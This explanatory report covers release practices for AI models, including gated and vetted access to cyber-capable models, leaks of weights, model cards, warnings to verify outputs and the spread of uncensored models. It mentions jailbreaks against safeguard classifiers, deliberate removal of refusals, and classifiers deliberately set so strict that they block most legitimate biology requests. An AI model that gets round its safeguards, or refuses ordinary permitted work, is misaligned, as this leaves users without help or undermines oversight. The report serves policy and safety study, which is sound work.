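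LMSYS-Chat-1M collects conversations with 25 models from a public website. Its publishers kept the unsafe conversations, roughly 5% of the total, and labelled them so that safety researchers could find them. Users of the dataset must agree not to identify anyone in it or pass it on. The publishers can also require them to delete every copy. This is as close to a recall as a dataset publisher can get, but it relies on users to comply, and people who got the data from someone else never agreed to these terms.

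WMDP is a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers also use it to study how to make a model forget such knowledge, which requires examples of the texts it should forget. WMDP published the cybersecurity texts but restricted access to the biology texts.

The biology papers in the WMDP collection come from scientific journals, so a determined person could find them one by one. Gating the collection still makes sense, because an attacker who wants to restore knowledge that a developer filtered out of a model needs a suitable set of training texts, and the collection would save them the work of assembling one. The questions are less useful to an attacker, and other researchers need them to compare results.

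WMDP is probably the best example to follow when releasing a safety dataset, because it restricts the part that would help an attacker most and leaves the test open. A team that submits such a dataset to NeurIPS would still have to meet the conference's conditions for gated data.

### OpenAI's models for verified defenders

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals by accident, but here OpenAI did it on purpose. It kept the weights on its own servers and offered the model only to people it had vetted.

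OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber is part of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that began in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity on a website, and companies can apply through their OpenAI representative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026). The identity check uses a photo of a government document, which a company called Persona processes (Willison, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

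Users who pass the basic check get an existing model that interrupts security work less often, but not GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that users must further authenticate themselves as defenders to reach the higher tiers, and that the company was starting with a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI also gave the model to government testing institutes in the US and UK, which could examine its safeguards and capabilities.

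OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. Its example is a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The standard version declined to write a program exploiting the flaw, while the version for verified defenders wrote one. When asked to run the exploit against a live website, the defenders' version declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber set up the attack and tried it on a local test system.

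The second request included no evidence that the user had permission to attack the website. At the top level, OpenAI relies heavily on approving the right customers and monitoring what they do. At the middle level, the safeguards still block password theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding in a network or keeping access to it. Since 1 June 2026, individuals who use the most permissive models have also needed a phishing-resistant login method, because a stolen account would bypass all the earlier checks.

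The division between access levels changed within a month. In April, OpenAI presented GPT-5.4-Cyber's ability to analyze compiled software without its source code as new. By May, verified defenders could do this with GPT-5.5 instead of the special model. OpenAI now recommends the middle level for most security work.

GPT-5.5-Cyber differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer security requests, not in being more skilled, and OpenAI does not expect it to do better on every security test. Restricting access to it therefore protects the public only as well as GPT-5.5's safeguards do, because an attacker who bypasses them gets most of what GPT-5.5-Cyber offers without an identity check.

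### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic offers both open and vetted access without a separately fine-tuned model. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products, released in November, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but users have to apply for Mythos.

The safeguards on Fable are classifiers, separate AI systems that stop the main model from answering when they detect signs of misuse. A weaker model answers instead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5. For an honest user, this is better than a refusal, though the answer may be worse than Fable's own.

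When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it deliberately made the classifiers too strict. They blocked most requests about biology and chemistry, but fewer than 5% of all sessions triggered any block. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many harmful requests), although AISI had made progress towards one.

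Anthropic soon had to suspend both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak had prompted the US government to impose export controls, and that Anthropic added a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reports that access returned after a government review. Customers temporarily lost access, but everyone who came back got the repaired version.

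Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than the previous version, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If nearly all blocks were in these two fields, roughly three-quarters of the previous version's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

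Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocks doesn't confirm this, because the classifiers would also block less if they missed more real attacks.

### How Anthropic vets its users

About 40 organisations had access to the first Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a much wider scheme in October. The stated reason was that defenders need the strongest tools, even though the general models must block most security work. The table shows the programme's rules as of December.

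| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
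| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Every tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes Mythos. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical identity document and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their registration details. A company that tests other firms' security can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must be at least a year old, have two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier.

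Approved users also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can look for misuse, unless an organisation has an exemption, and OpenAI may limit its permissive models for customers who want no records kept. Keeping records makes sense for models that can attack computer systems, but it rules out some of the confidential work that people choose open weights for.

### When a gated copy leaks

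Gated access to weights fails if even one dishonest or careless recipient leaks them. Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public message board. In January 2024, a model from Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

If each of n recipients has a probability p of leaking the file, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

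1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for ten recipients, 33% for 40 and over 99% for 500. Real recipients vary, but each additional approval makes a leak more likely, even as it makes the model more useful to science. A gate that works for a few trusted colleagues may therefore fail for a whole research field.

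Gating access to a model can be useful even if the model later leaks. If defenders need three months to fix a flaw that the model can exploit, a gate that holds for three months gives them enough time. A publisher can also give each recipient a slightly different copy, which may show who leaked it and discourages carelessness. Mistral's chief executive said its leaked model carried a watermark, but the watermark didn't let the company recover the copies.

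If permanent publication of a model would be unacceptable, its developers should not send the weights to hundreds of people under any agreement. Hosted access is safer because approved users get an account and never receive the weights. It requires secure servers, and a user may still copy some of the model's skills by training another model on its answers. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for this kind of copying.

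### Slow and uneven approval

Manual approval can hold up honest users without explanation. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user describes being rejected on Hugging Face after Meta's website had approved them for the same model. Someone replied that the publisher makes these decisions and Hugging Face normally doesn't intervene.

Requests for Meta's image model SAM 3.1 show similar problems. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart from the Harbin Institute of Technology asks Meta to reconsider a rejection, explaining that the work is non-commercial robotics research. An independent researcher makes a similar appeal in landrock0720's *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*. The founder of an Australian company was still waiting for an answer in chris16482's *Access request review for SAM 3.1 gated repository*.

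These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is, since people who get access quickly have no reason to post about it. Meta may also have had good reasons that it did not share. Publishers could show how common the problem is by reporting how many requests they receive, how many they approve and how long they take to decide, but these figures are hard to find.

Some gates also inconvenience honest users without stopping anyone else. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user who had waited a long time for several Llama models learned that another publisher, Unsloth, offered ungated copies. Llama's licence lets people redistribute the model, so Meta's gate mainly collects names and agreements. A publisher who wants a gate to restrict access must also forbid redistribution.

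A small team can avoid most of these problems by stating its criteria on the download page, promising an answer within a fixed time and naming a second person who can approve requests when the usual reviewer is away. It should leave an incomplete application pending and ask for the missing information rather than reject it, because a rejected user on Hugging Face cannot request access again.

### Who decides what is legitimate

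Vetting gives companies power over who can study or defend computer systems. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and writes that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to rely on objective criteria and automated identity checks instead. This should reduce favouritism, but OpenAI still chooses the criteria, and an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do.

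Anthropic leaves more room for judgement. According to an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. It reviews every applicant for Specialized Access with the US government, so a power company outside the US may need US approval to test its systems at this level.

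A hostile state could easily supply a fixed list of documents, which is a good reason to have someone judge each application. The provider is well placed to do so because it can see account records that an outside board would lack. Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, and those who qualify for a lower tier get that access while they wait.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The proposal for a safe harbour for AI testers objected to this kind of clause. An independent appeal would help, even if it came after the provider suspended the account.

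Academics who study attacks have particular difficulty getting access. An independent researcher can get only Defense Access, which does not cover writing exploits. A university can apply for Red Team Access, but the required evidence suits companies, government teams and professional testers, so a research group may struggle to provide it. It may have to use an open model instead. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier without asking its developer.

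## Documentation and the advice to verify outputs

People who download a checkpoint usually know only what its publisher wrote about it. On Hugging Face, the download page displays the model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. The usual template has sections on bias, risks and limitations. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that publishers don't have to fill them in. The equivalent document for a dataset is called a datasheet.

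### What a card and a datasheet should contain

The card of a fine-tuned model should first name the exact base model and version, so that users can look up its licence, test results and known faults. It should also name any other model that wrote training examples or scored answers. Chae and colleagues offer a template that puts this history ahead of test scores, because users otherwise can't tell where a model's refusals or opinions came from. The history also matters because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up hidden traits from training data that another model wrote. This happens most easily when the two models share a base.

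The card should then describe the training data, the intended uses and the uses the publisher considers unsuitable. The safety tests should follow, with the number of requests, the date, and who or what judged the answers. Publishers using the template describe how the model responded to direct harmful requests, reworded ones, role-play and conversations that escalate over several turns, but numerical test scores are optional. Scores should be required for fine-tuned models, because even harmless training data can weaken refusals, and users can't tell that this has happened unless the publisher reports results from before and after fine-tuning.

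The model card should have a section that lists known failures and whatever the team did not test. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) recommends listing gaps such as demographic groups missing from the test data, and recommends that developers who don't know the risks at least record that they considered them. The card should also give a contact for safety reports and state that the results apply only to this release, so anyone who fine-tunes the model again has to repeat the tests.

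A datasheet should state who collected the data and how, which model (if any) generated the text, whether the people in it agreed to be included, what the filters removed and what they probably missed. Authors who submit a dataset to NeurIPS already have to provide some of this in machine-readable form. A datasheet also needs a contact address that someone monitors.

The full template from Chae and colleagues takes up several pages, and they acknowledge that long disclosures can obscure the useful parts. A small team could fit the essentials on one page.

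### A vague warning and a specific one

Suppose a team has fine-tuned a small model to answer medical questions. Its card might carry this warning:

> This model may produce inaccurate or harmful content. Users should verify its outputs.

Or it might carry this one, with invented figures:

> We asked this model and its base model the same 300 questions about doses. This model got 90 wrong and the base model got 41 wrong. Most of the errors were adult doses given for children. This model answered 70 of 440 harmful requests, and the base model answered 12. We tested only single questions in English. This model should not be used for doses or in a service for patients.

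A developer at a clinic can act on the specific warning by blocking questions about doses, adding a filter for harmful requests or choosing the base model instead. The vague warning applies equally to the base model and nearly every other language model, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on vague warnings like this, without explaining what the model's developer tested or how the model failed.

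### What published cards contain

In the largest recent count, *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) searched 461,181 model cards, collected from Hugging Face in July 2024, for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and related subjects. Only 14% had one. About 85% of those sections contained no real information about risks, mostly because the uploader had left the template's placeholder text unchanged. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had a section with real information. Many of these sections were copies, since the whole collection contained only 2,672 distinct risk sections.

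Other studies looked at models that people are known to use. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic tool over 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 model cards, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) includes a check of 18 popular ones.

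| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards | A section on risks or limitations | 14% |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards | Real information about risks | 2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | A safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
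| Chae and colleagues | 500 models | "Safety-specific fields" | 75.2% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 cards | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |

The samples and standards both differ. The 75.2% seems to come from a search for keywords that include "capabilities", "availability" and "ecosystem", so a card that merely praised the model could count. The tool that Erfan and colleagues used probably undercounts, since it found a statement of intended use in none of the 97,940 models, which can't be right. Mamirov and colleagues found that many cards mention safety evaluation only superficially, whereas over 90% cover the model's architecture and performance measures. They also found information about usage under 97 different headings, which makes it hard to search for.

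Academic releases are probably better documented than most. Among the text-generation models in Erfan and colleagues' sample that linked to a paper and named a dataset, 61.6% recorded limitations and 26.4% recorded a safety-risk assessment. For models that did neither, the figures were 6.7% and 4.8%.

Automatically generated documentation is a particular problem for fine-tuned models. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of 1.86 million models had a model card, with a median length of about 238 words. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Software can fill in the training settings, but not how the model fails. The base model's card may not help much either. Chae and colleagues found fewer safety-related terms on the cards of Qwen models, the most common starting point for fine-tuning, than on those of models from Meta or Google.

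Cards often leave out the training data too. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues studied, models with undisclosed training data accounted for 43.1% of downloads in 2025. Disclosure has declined partly because large generative models have taken much of the place of the small models for classifying and searching text that dominated downloads in the early years. A team that fine-tunes a recent base model often can't find out what data that model was trained on. In that case, the card should state that the base model's data are unknown, because users may take a blank field for an oversight.

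### Who has to do the checking

The advice to verify outputs appears in some form in the limitations sections of papers, on model cards and in chat interfaces. ChatGPT's interface displays a notice that it "can make mistakes". Providers also put the advice in their contracts. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 required users to evaluate outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing them.

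The advice to verify outputs leaves users to decide which answers need checking, find a reliable source and bear the consequences if they miss an error. Open-source licences similarly shift risk to users by disclaiming warranties and limiting the publisher's liability.

There are limits to how much responsibility a publisher can transfer to users by advising them to verify outputs. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The case involved a company and its own customers, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat a university that uploads model weights.

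Courts hold professionals responsible for checking model outputs, and judges in several countries have penalised lawyers who filed documents with citations that a model had invented. A public database listed 1,434 cases involving such AI errors by May 2026. Nobody can turn that count into an error rate without knowing how many filings involved AI. But many lawyers failed to check their citations even though they have the training and a professional duty to do so.

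### The disappearing medical disclaimer

Language models have largely stopped including disclaimers when they answer medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

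The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure from four. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, so some answers without one may still have included that advice. For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second number doesn't match their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, and a simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10%.

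The old disclaimers were also oddly distributed across topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can poison someone. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. They did not measure whether disclaimers change what patients do, so their study can't show that anyone was worse off without them. Someone publishing a fine-tuned medical model probably can't rely on the base model to add a warning, so the application would need to add it.

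### Experiments on warnings

General warnings have done poorly in experiments. In a randomised trial that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students who saw "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed the model's diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no warning. In another study, people who had learned to distrust AI as a source became more sceptical of it in general, but specific false claims from a model influenced them just as much.

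Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a reminder to verify advice with two other approaches. They recruited 400 people online, about 100 per condition, and asked each person to answer two hard logic questions and count the beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The control group saw plain advice. The other three groups saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left for them to work out.

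The main measure compares how often people follow good and bad advice:

R = (share of good advice followed) / (share of bad advice followed)

R is the share of good advice that people follow divided by the share of bad advice that they follow. If they follow 70% of good advice and 50% of bad advice, R is 1.4. If they can't tell good advice from bad, R is 1. A warning that only makes people ignore the model more often may leave R unchanged.

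| Shown with the advice | Logic questions | Jar estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to verify | R improved significantly | Less weight on the advice, no clear gain in R |
| Uncertain words highlighted | Rejected more bad advice, no clear gain in R | Less willing to adopt good advice in full |
| Answer only implied | Rejected more bad advice, no clear gain in R | Rejected more bad advice, but on one measure also more good advice |

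None of the three significantly changed accuracy. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right on their own and 46.1% after seeing advice that was correct half the time. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

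The reminder's success on the logic questions is encouraging for such a simple measure, but it rests on only two questions. Bo and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a change of about 0.4 in R, so they could have missed smaller effects. They also picked tasks that a search engine would not solve, so participants could verify an answer only by thinking it through again, whereas users who follow a model card's advice to check a dose would look it up. People may also learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

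*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that where a disclaimer was placed made no significant difference to how much 52 people felt it had influenced them. This is weak evidence, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most effective version.

### Cues that help people check

Information that makes checking easier, such as a source to compare an answer against, seems to work better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a large preregistered experiment that tested eight types of answer, which differed in features such as explanations and sources. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, links to sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong ones. An explanation can make even a wrong answer feel complete.

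Documentation also helps when it describes where a model tends to fail. In a 2023 study across three kinds of task, people who had read such a description caught more of the AI's errors. Statements of uncertainty can help if they are accurate. When researchers matched the wording of a model's explanations to its confidence, people's trust in the model came closer to its accuracy.

Another approach is to force people to think before they accept an answer, for instance by delaying it or hiding the recommendation. Earlier studies found that this can reduce blind reliance on AI. But when Bo and colleagues tested a similar method, implied answers, people took significantly longer without becoming more accurate.

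Even an accurate model may not help the people who use it. In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using its usual resources. A model card that reports only the score on medical questions may therefore mislead readers about how much the model will help patients.

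### How much checking achieves

Suppose a share e of a model's answers is wrong, users check a share c of all answers, and they catch a share d of the errors in those they check. The share of answers that remain wrong and uncaught is

e(1 − cd)

If 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and users check 20% of all answers and catch 80% of the errors in those they check, 8.4% of answers will still contain uncaught errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and users check 20 of those and catch 16, which leaves 84. To cut the remaining errors to 5%, users would have to check 62.5% of all answers, and few people would bother with a tool that needed so much supervision.

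A specific warning helps users find more errors with the same amount of checking. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 answers concern doses and 30% of those are wrong, as on the invented card above. If users check exactly those 200 answers, they find 48 of the 60 dose errors, three times as many errors as before, and 5.2% of all answers remain wrong.

The formula assumes that users choose answers to check at random. In practice they probably check the ones that look odd, so a fluent and plausible mistake is more likely to go unnoticed than these figures suggest.

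### Harms that checking cannot reduce

Verifying outputs protects people who want a correct answer and can recognise one. It does not stop a fraudster from using a convincing fake bank letter. If someone asks for instructions for a weapon, verification makes the harm worse because it helps them find the mistakes.

Verification also comes too late when reading the output causes the harm. A teenager who gets abuse or encouragement to self-harm from a school chatbot has already seen it, and checking its accuracy doesn't help. Confirming that a leaked address is correct makes the privacy breach worse. The people whom an output insults, impersonates or exposes usually can't check it because they aren't the ones using the model.

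Some users can't verify a model's output. A patient may not know where to look up a dose, and a beginner who asks for code may not recognise a security flaw in it. Nobody reads the output when one program passes it straight to another.

### Honest disclosure or a substitute for testing

There is a good case for including the general warning anyway. It is true and easy to add, and some users still don't know that a model can make up a fluent answer. It also makes clear that a research checkpoint is not a finished product. Leaving it out would make the card less honest, and the reminder in Bo and colleagues' experiment helped somewhat on one task.

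Critics of disclosure rules argue that consumers rarely benefit from labels and privacy notices. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for developers with the technical skill to use them. This is a fair answer for the clinic's developer, but the clinic's patients will probably never see the card. Any protection they get has to come from the model or the application, and the developer can provide it only if the card describes the model's actual faults.

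Advice to verify outputs becomes a problem when it replaces testing. A publisher has the base model, the training data and the fine-tuned checkpoint, and can run 440 harmful requests through both models once. If it doesn't, thousands of users may each have to discover the same fault, some by being hurt. A team that has run no safety tests should say so on the model card. A statement such as "we have not tested whether this model still refuses harmful requests" gives developers a clear reason to test it before using it.

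## What happens to a model after release

A model card describes the checkpoint its publisher uploaded, but many people will use a version that others have changed. Suppose a university publishes a small model fine-tuned to answer medical questions. One user compresses it to run on a laptop, another merges it with a role-play model, and a third uploads the compressed copy to a different site under a new name. A developer then builds an app on that copy without seeing the university's page.

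Compression and merging can change how the model behaves and weaken its safeguards. In the simplest kind of merge, two models fine-tuned from the same base weights θ₀, with changes Δ₁ and Δ₂, produce

θ = θ₀ + λΔ₁ + (1 − λ)Δ₂

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the first model's share. With λ = 0.5, half of each model's change survives. The merged model may still give adult doses for children, or it may not, and neither parent's test results would settle the question.

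A copy can also contain malware that its original publisher did not put there. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious ones, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. A scan finds only the kinds of malware it looks for. Hugging Face disabled the five models, but one copy stayed online at Ollama, another site that distributes models. Hugging Face shows users the results of a malware scan before they download a model, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

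### Two counts of uncensored models

The most detailed evidence on how models spread is about uncensored models, which have had their trained refusals deliberately removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 prolific publishers.

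The search produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected about 30% as irrelevant and sorted the rest into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 harmful datasets. These totals are rough estimates, because nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human judgements and 10a Labs did not measure how many models the search missed.

In an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. They started with 1,218 models they had already labelled and some known datasets, then trained a classifier that used the lines of descent among models and datasets to infer which other models were uncensored.

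| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as uncensored | Somebody removed the model's safeguards on purpose | The model lacks proper safeguards and can produce harmful content |
| Models that never had safety training | Excluded by the definition | Included |
| Compressed copies and merges | Counted separately | Included in the total |
| Check on the labels | None | 84 models, all confirmed |
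| Total | 3,471 originals, or 12,182 with copies and merges | 11,598 |

The similar totals in the last row are mostly a coincidence, since the two studies counted different things over different periods. The most popular model in Lin and colleagues' count, with more than 19 million downloads, was a raw text predictor from Mistral that had no safeguards to remove. Their download figures are therefore a poor measure of demand for deliberately uncensored models.

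Lin and colleagues' check suggests that few of the 11,598 models they identified as uncensored were misclassified. If all 84 models in a random sample are correctly classified, the error rate among the 11,598 is probably below 3.5%, or about 400 models. The check does not measure how many uncensored models the classifier missed.

### Why deleting the original leaves the copies

A compressed copy is a complete model in its own file, usually on another account's page, so it remains available when the original publisher deletes the model. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original. Other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of one publisher's 192 models, more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged fewer than two.

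Copies on other sites are harder still to remove. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms. If each of k copies has a probability q of being found and removed, independently of the others, the chance of removing them all is

qᵏ

If each online copy of a model independently has a 90% chance of being removed, the chance of removing them all is 73% for three copies and 35% for ten. Even removing them all would leave the copies on people's own computers.

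Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of them takes public requests and has received about 3,000 comments, including requests. Another had converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 6% were uncensored. Accounts like these can also compress an ordinary research checkpoint without its publisher asking.

10a Labs suggests that changes at these few accounts would affect the supply more than action against the original publishers, 61% of whom had released only one uncensored model. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says that copies of that account's models remain elsewhere, but does not count them. If few people had re-uploaded the models, the account's disappearance reduced the supply more than removing hundreds of originals would have. Someone else could still take over the conversion work,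 since it is largely automatic.

### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. GPT-5 classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The other 75% were ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of all the applications, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

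The malicious category behind the 25% figure includes programs for hacking, fraud and malware, but also any application whose content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which is a vague standard for an AI classifier to apply. The figure also describes only what people published and doesn't measure how much harm they did. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a like) in total, an average of seven each, so many probably had few users.

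The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before a new automated tool greatly increased the supply of uncensored models in November 2025, and it coincided with the growth of Ollama, which lets a developer add a model with a single command. 10a Labs concludes that developers respond more to how easy a model is to use than to how many models exist. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because AI applications of every kind were multiplying in the same period.

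Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, including sites for erotic role-play and for writing malicious code. At least 25 of the 98 open models behind them (25.5%) were being used in breach of their licences, and the publishers would have little chance of enforcing those licences in court.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face wrote most of its rules on harmful models after a dispute in 2022. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a hateful section of the message board 4chan. He let the resulting bot post there more than 30,000 times, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face with a public demo. When a graduate student gave the demo four harmless tweets, one reply was a racial slur and another was an antisemitic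 conspiracy theory.

Hugging Face's terms let it remove anything that concerned it, but it had no policy on which models to remove. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demo and the one-click deployment. Staff later decided to block access completely.

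Delangue's first proposal was reasonable. The base model and the posts were public, so a capable person could repeat the fine-tuning, but the demo let people without that skill use the model. Switching off the demo would have stopped much casual misuse and left the weights available to researchers who study hate speech. But someone could still have used the weights to run a bot like Kilcher's, and Hugging Face had no established way to decide who should get them.

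In August 2022, Hugging Face published a content policy with clear rules for comments but none for models and datasets. It extended the rules to models and datasets in June 2023. Staff would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value and said the company preferred users and model owners to settle problems between themselves, with staff intervening only when necessary.

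### Hugging Face's rules and tools

The current policy prohibits all sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. It also bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to reduce the risk that people will use it to generate child abuse or pro-terror material.

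Anyone can flag a model, which opens a discussion on its page. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes most of the measures that may follow.

| Measure | Effect | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| "Not For All Audiences" tag | Visitors see a warning first | Anyone can click past it |
| Lower visibility | The model loses its place in trending lists and feeds | People with a link can still download it |
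| Gate | Users must request access | Approved users can pass the files on |
| Making the model private | The public can no longer see it | Existing copies still work |
| Disabling access | Nobody can download it from that page | Existing copies still work |
| Suspending the account | The uploader can't use the account | Other accounts can keep their copies |

Staff sometimes give owners a chance to fix the problem. In the thread *Illegal or restricted content*, no-mad, a Hugging Face staff member, told a demo's owner that its gallery broke the rules. The owner could still edit the demo, and staff would restore it once the owner removed the material or added safeguards. In another thread, no-mad told a different owner that they were responsible for keeping their demo legal and within the rules, even if they could not control how people used it.

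Hugging Face has not always applied its rules consistently. In 2023, it removed voice models that imitated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing, because the underlying software's licence prohibited political use. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that similar models of President Biden stayed online. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would treat such songs as legitimate satire. Other people's work can therefore be taken down because of a clause that a developer copied into a licence without much thought.

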